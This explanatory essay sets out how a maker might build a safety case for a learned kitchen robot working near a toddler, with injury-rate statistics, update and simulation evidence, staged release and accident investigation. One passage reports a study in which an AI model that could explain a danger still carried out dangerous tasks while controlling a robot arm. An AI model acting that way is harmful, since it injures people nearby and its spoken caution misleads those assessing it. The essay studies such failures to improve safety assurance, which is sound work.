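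A maker could write a similar requirement for a network that detects children in a kitchen. Writing one for a VLA is much harder, because nobody can specify the correct arm movement for clearing a table as precisely as a box around a pedestrian. AMLAS mainly addresses networks that finish learning before deployment, especially classifiers. Even one such network takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a network in a pedestrian emergency braking system, reports that the AMLAS process results in 34 pieces of safety evidence.

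The third method, UL 4600, is a standard for autonomous products that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains that it requires claims, arguments and evidence throughout a product's life, and that both the maker and an independent assessor check conformity. The standard gives designers long lists of points to consider. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) says that many of these points apply to other machines, but that the standard uses road vehicles as its worked example. A robot maker would have to add points about what a robot encounters in a home, such as hot pans and toddlers. The standard covers foreseeable misuse, such as a child riding on the robot. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but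 possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

Independent assessment matters because people arguing that their own product is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Critics also say that safety cases handle uncertainty badly and can give false assurance. A maker could address these problems by paying outside engineers to challenge each claim and publishing the objections it could not answer.

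### A kitchen with a child in it

Suppose a maker wants to sell a 40 kg wheeled robot that tidies a kitchen while a two-year-old plays there. Each of its two arms can push with at most 50 N. Its task list covers wiping the table and tidying toys, plastic dishes and packets of dry food. The list excludes cooking and handling knives, medicine, cleaning products or hot drinks.

The top claim might be that this robot, running a stated version of its software, causes at most one serious injury per 10 million hours in such kitchens. At that illustrative rate, a household that ran the robot eight hours a day would have one serious injury about every 3,400 years on average, but a million such households would have nearly 300 a year.

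Three claims would have to support the top one, each replacing one of the lost protections.

| Claim | What it replaces | Evidence needed | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stays bounded when the policy errs | Low power | Impact and clamping tests with the worst possible commands | A heavy pan within the robot's reach |
| Dangerous errors are rare enough in the homes served | Explicit programming | Hours of use, simulated scenes and near misses, graded by severity | Test homes without toddlers, or a new version of the policy |
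| The robot refuses unlisted tasks or makes them safe | Routine tasks | Dangerous requests made while the robot is working | A plastic cup that turns out to hold hot tea |

To test the first claim, engineers should disconnect the policy and send the robot the worst commands they can devise, because the claim has to hold whatever the policy does. The wheels may be a bigger problem than the arms. At 0.14 m/s, the 40 kg robot has about 0.39 J of kinetic energy, the most that the sustained limit allows for an adult's clamped chest. At 1.3 m/s it has 34 J. The limits for workers do not cover two-year-olds, so the maker would have to choose an even lower speed near the child, or fit a soft bumper, and justify the choice.

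The scope also has to limit the objects around the robot. A 100 g plastic bowl that falls 0.9 m hits with just under 1 J, and a 2 kg cast-iron pan with about 18 J. Leaving pans off the task list doesn't stop the robot from knocking one off the worktop. The scope therefore has to exclude anything heavy or hot within the robot's reach, which is weak protection because it relies on the owner to clear the worktop every day.

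For the second claim, the maker has to count dangerous errors separately from failed tasks. *SafeCasa* (2026) did this for a learned policy in simulated household pick-and-place tasks. The 71 failures in one test set included more than two dozen safe attempts and more than two dozen unsafe ones. Across that test set, the robot dropped an object 34 times because of an unstable grasp and 5 times because it let go too early. In one case from the project, the robot released an object onto a burner grate instead of a plate, and the object fell over or onto the floor.

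The phrase "in the homes served" also needs evidence. Hawkins and colleagues' SACE guidance warns that a description listing only "people" may miss differences between children and adults that affect safety. Standard tests have the same weakness. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) explains that industrial test methods assume healthy working adults who know the risks. Some standards test person-detecting sensors with cylinders and cones, including some covered in dark material resembling black corduroy trousers. A kitchen robot would also need tests that represent a crawling toddler, a child half hidden under the table and a small hand reaching up to the worktop.

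The third claim is easy to test badly, because a model that can describe a danger may still carry out a dangerous task. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) describes an AI model that could explain why a knife in a toy basket might cut a child. When the same model controlled a robot arm, it refused none of 15 dangerous tasks. It carried out the harm in 4 trials and failed in the other 11 only because it was clumsy. Of the model's notes from 464 steps of robot control, only three mentioned the harm. Nearly all its cautious remarks were about its own movements, such as not dragging the blade.

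A maker that tested this model only by questioning it would have found good evidence for a false claim. The maker therefore has to run the refusal tests while the robot is working, and a task list enforced by separate software would be easier to defend than the model's judgement. The maker must also decide who may change the list. Tsai and colleagues point out that a homeowner's ban on entering a room and a guest's request to enter it may both reach the robot as ordinary language. They want a safety claim to name the harm it prevents, the evidence and assumptions behind it, who can change or bypass the protection, and how the robot can still recover.

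### How many hours would it take?

At a 99% success rate, the robot in Rachman and colleagues' example fails 100 times a day. Ten million hours is 1.25 million eight-hour days, in which it would fail 125 million times. To meet the target, at most one of those failures can seriously injure someone. At a 99.9% success rate, the limit would still be one in 12.5 million failures, so most of the safety has to come from making failures harmless.

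Direct evidence for the target takes a very long time to collect. Suppose serious injuries happen independently at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of having none in *n* hours is

e^(−*λn*)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an injury-free record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, which gives *λ* = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*

To show a rate of at most one serious injury per 10 million hours, the maker needs *n* = 30 million hours without one. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 8 hours a day collects 80,000 hours a day and reaches that total in 375 days. A fleet of 100 working the same hours would need more than a century.

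A robot that meets the target may still fail this test. One that exactly meets it would cause an average of three serious injuries in 30 million hours, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. A robot ten times safer would still have about a 26% chance of causing at least one. After one injury, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the fleet would need 47 million hours in total, or about 590 days, to meet the target.

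The formula also assumes that the recorded hours resemble the hours the safety claim covers. If a small child is in the kitchen for 5% of the time, 30 million hours include only 1.5 million with a child present. Even if no serious injuries occurred, the record would only show a rate around children of at most one per 500,000 hours, which is twenty times the target rate. Ten thousand robots that share a policy also fail in the same situations, so a popular new product, such as a toy that looks like a sponge, could lead to many injuries at once.

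The same rule applies to trials. If a model never refuses in 15 attempts, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 20%, which is the limit the researchers report. To show that a robot carries out fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests, a maker would need to test it on about 3,000 dangerous requests of the kinds households make, without a single failure.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues discuss this problem for driverless cars. Earlier research had found that some systems need to be so reliable that demonstrating it through failure-free operation alone would take an infeasible amount of testing. Evidence from design and analysis can reduce that amount, but they call it an open question how to combine this evidence with test results in a statistically sound way.

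### What a model update does to the evidence

The hours collected over the 375 days count as evidence only if the robot stays the same throughout. If the maker replaces the policy every 30 days, 10,000 robots collect 2.4 million hours on each version. If no serious injury occurs in those hours, the maker can show only that the rate is at most one per 800,000 hours. The fleet would need 125,000 robots to collect 30 million hours in a month.

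Discarding all the old evidence after each update may be too strict, but keeping all of it assumes that the new policy is no more dangerous than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a method between these extremes. Assessors first state how confident they are that the new situation is no worse than the old one. The method then reports the lowest confidence justified by any set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

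In their example, a driverless car moves from winter to summer conditions. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, and 80% confident that the chance of failure per driving scenario is below 1 in 10,000 in each season. The car then completes 200 summer scenarios without a failure. Confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios is 84.4% without winter evidence, and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. The 1,000 winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones, and adding more winter scenarios helps less and less.

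This example assumes that the car's software doesn't change, and the researchers leave updates to later work. Being 90% confident that a retrained policy is no worse would be harder to justify than being 90% confident about the weather, because a change that improves one behaviour can worsen another. When researchers steered the π0.5 model to handle swapped objects better, for example, it got worse at following reworded instructions.

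Some of the evidence for the kitchen robot's safety would still hold after an update. Its motor would still be unable to push with more than 50 N, and the hob would still be locked. Evidence about a safety filter would hold only partly, because the new policy may send more dangerous commands to the same filter. This is a good reason to rest as much of the case as possible on the first claim. For the rest, the maker should repeat the tests on each new version and count that version's hours separately.

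### Simulation and near misses

Sinha and colleagues point out that testing safety in the real world is unsafe, slow and expensive. They conclude that the safety case for a general-purpose robot has to rest on question-and-answer tests, simulation and a limited number of real trials. They also want testing to continue after release and failures to be graded by severity.

A simulator can send a child running into the robot's path 100,000 times without hurting anybody. If the robot never hits the simulated child, the upper bound on the collision rate is 3 in 100,000 for scenes like these. That is weak evidence about a real kitchen if the simulator gets the grip of a wet floor or the movements of a toddler wrong. The maker can check by repeating some scenes with a padded dummy. If the simulator predicts contact in 2% of scenes but the robot hits the dummy in 6% of trials, the maker should trust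 the simulator's estimates for rarer events even less.

Near misses provide evidence sooner because they are more common than serious injuries. Suppose a near miss is any event in which the filter has to stop an arm within 5 cm of a person, and one in 1,000 leads to a serious injury. If the fleet has 60 near misses in a million hours, the 95% upper bound on the near-miss rate is about 74 per million hours. That corresponds to at most 0.74 serious injuries per 10 million hours, so it takes a million hours instead of 30 million to show that the fleet meets the target.

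The weak point is the ratio of one in 1,000, which is invented for this example. If the true ratio is one in 100, the same record allows 7.4 serious injuries per 10 million hours. The ratio can also change when the policy does, and it leaves out dangers that the filter never detects, such as a bottle of pills left beside a child. Near misses are most useful for finding faults and comparing versions. They could support a claim about the injury rate only after enough real injuries had occurred for the maker to check the ratio.

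### What staged release buys

A maker can start with a few homes and add more as long as the robots keep operating safely. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, proposes a formal version in which each stage is small enough to keep the risk acceptable, and safe operation during that stage builds confidence for the next.

Aviation works somewhat like this. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft might make only 1,000 test flights before certification, whereas Airbus's A320 series had already made over 62 million flights. The paper argues that regulators initially need enough confidence for perhaps the first six months with a small fleet, rather than for the aircraft type's whole lifetime. Experience from those months then supports the next six with a larger fleet.

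Testing alone is a poor basis for such an expansion. Suppose 100 robots work eight hours a day for 90 days without a serious injury. That is 72,000 hours, so the upper bound on the serious injury rate is one per 24,000 hours. At that rate, 1,000 robots working the same schedule would cause 30 serious injuries over the next 90 days. Any tenfold increase in hours gives the same result, because a rate of 3/*n* over 10*n* hours is 30 injuries, where *n* is the number of hours in the first period. If the maker only doubles the hours, the figure is 6.

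Staging limits the damage, since the maker would presumably stop after the first injury or two, but somebody still has to get hurt first. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a set of slides on autonomous vehicles, concludes that these schemes "won't work the way you hope they will". Its warning applies most strongly to a maker that has little besides a clean test record. Aircraft makers start from extensive design evidence, and the kitchen robot would need comparable evidence from its weak motors, locks and filters before it entered the first home.

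A restricted task list makes each stage more informative. A thousand hours of folding towels provide almost no evidence about whether a robot can handle dishes safely, so the maker should add tasks one at a time and count the hours for each separately. The list also lets the robot check whether it is within its approved limits, which have to cover the room as well as the task. A robot approved only for kitchens without hot pans has to notice when someone puts a hot pan on the worktop.

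Remote supervision helps most when the supervisor acts before the dangerous step. Hawkins and colleagues' SACE guidance cites experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steer stably after taking over from an automated car, and a toddler could cross the kitchen several times in that time. Supervisors also lose skill when they rarely intervene, and they may override a robot that is behaving safely because they misread what it is doing. So a supervisor is more useful for approving a request to move a glass bowl than for reacting once the bowl is falling. These requests can also show the maker which unlisted tasks people want.

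### Investigating accidents

Even a good safety case will contain mistakes, and accidents are one way to find them. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Alan Winfield and colleagues propose that every robot carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would keep timestamped records of sensor readings, the robot's decisions, motor commands and actual motor positions, as well as speech, battery level, network connection and the robot's location.

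The paper works through an imaginary accident. Rose, an elderly woman with an assistance robot, climbs on a chair, falls and lies on the floor until a neighbour finds her. The robot should have called for help but wandered around instead. Investigators interview the neighbour, the paramedics, a cleaner and Rose herself, and read the robot's black box, which shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub and that its sensors gave faulty data.

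The investigators then use why-because analysis, starting from the accident and asking what caused it, then what caused each cause. They test every link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. The robot did not cause the fall. It failed to raise the alarm because repeated cleaning with disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its sensors and because the fall detector depended on the hub. Rose had also forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it used the same hub and would not have worked either. The investigators recommend a backup connection through the mobile network, among other changes.

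A learned policy would need a fuller record. Investigators should be able to feed the same images and instruction to the same version of the policy and get the same movement, so the recorder has to store the software version and any random numbers the policy used. They could then remove an object from the images and see whether the movement changes. This would apply the why-because test to a network whose internal workings nobody can interpret, though it would show only which inputs mattered, not why.

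The recorder must also keep its data for long enough. A car's event recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds, which is enough for a collision, and a flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours. But some hazards in the home, such as a blanket left on a heater, can take hours or days to cause harm. A home robot would need to keep several weeks of records, at least as a compact log of what it moved and where it put it.

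Aviation separates safety investigations from questions of blame, so that people can report mistakes openly. Airlines and hospitals also investigate near misses themselves. Winfield and colleagues found no comparable system for robots that work among people, and they did not settle who should investigate. Without an outside investigator, a family would depend on the goodwill of the maker, which has the data but may face a lawsuit.

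### How safe is safe enough?

SACE assumes somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe", and AMLAS also takes its risk targets from outside. The AMLAS guidance (Hawkins et al.) says such criteria can come from an existing system, existing standards or the views of the people concerned. For a home robot, there are three main candidates.

The strictest standard is that the new robot should be as safe as earlier home robots. This resembles a common principle in transport that a new system should be no worse than the one it replaces. It protects people who never asked for the robot, such as a visiting child. But a robot vacuum is safe partly because it does so little, and a robot that lifts dishes will rarely be as safe. The standard would also forbid a robot that prevented ten falls for every injury it caused. And there is no reliable injury rate for robot vacuums to compare with.

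A human helper is a more natural comparison, since the robot takes over chores that people do. AMLAS uses similar reasoning for cancer screening, where the acceptable error rates take account of how well human experts perform. But nobody records how often people hurt a child while tidying a kitchen, so researchers would first have to measure that. The standard would also depend on whether they chose an average adult, who is sometimes tired or distracted, or a careful parent, who knows that the child puts everything in their mouth. SACE acknowledges that people may not accept the same risk from a machine as from a person.

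The third candidate is to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, a principle from British safety law. The maker has to keep adding protections until the next one would cost far more than the reduction in risk is worth. This doesn't require comparing the robot with a vacuum or a parent, and it stops a maker from leaving out a cheap protection because the robot already meets a target. At $30 each, hob locks for 10,000 robots would cost $300,000, which seems reasonable if they prevent even one severe burn. But the principle alone does not set a level of risk above which a robot is too dangerous to sell, and the maker is the first to calculate what is reasonable.

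SACE (Hawkins et al.) notes that the people who accept a risk are often not those who bear it. Car engineers judge the risk to passengers and pedestrians, and a robot maker would judge the risk to a two-year-old. That is a strong reason for a ceiling on risk that the maker cannot trade against cost or convenience. A sensible ceiling would be the risk from a careful adult doing the same chores, and the maker would also have a duty to reduce the risk as far below that as is reasonably practicable. The comparison with a robot vacuum would still suit the risk of contact with the robot's own body, since weak motors and low speeds could bring that risk close to that of the old robots.

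### What makers have published

So far, makers have published pieces of evidence but not the argument that a safety case needs. They report a head-injury score for NEO but no impact speed, specifications for Figure 03 but no contact force, and the result of Figure's trial in 30 homes but no count of safety interventions.

Even if nobody was seriously injured in the 65,000 hours that Agility Robotics reports, the upper bound on the rate of serious injuries would be one per 22,000 hours. Those robots also worked in industry rather than in homes.

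A maker can show a safety case to an assessor without publishing it, so the gaps in these figures do not mean that no company has written one. But outsiders cannot check an unpublished case. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who argues that buyers should ask a company to show how its robots learn from failures instead of trusting a polished video. The advice is sound, although his firm has a commercial interest in it. A maker could start by publishing the top claim and scope of its safety case, the injuries and near misses for each software version, and the number of hours its robots have run unsupervised with a child in the room.
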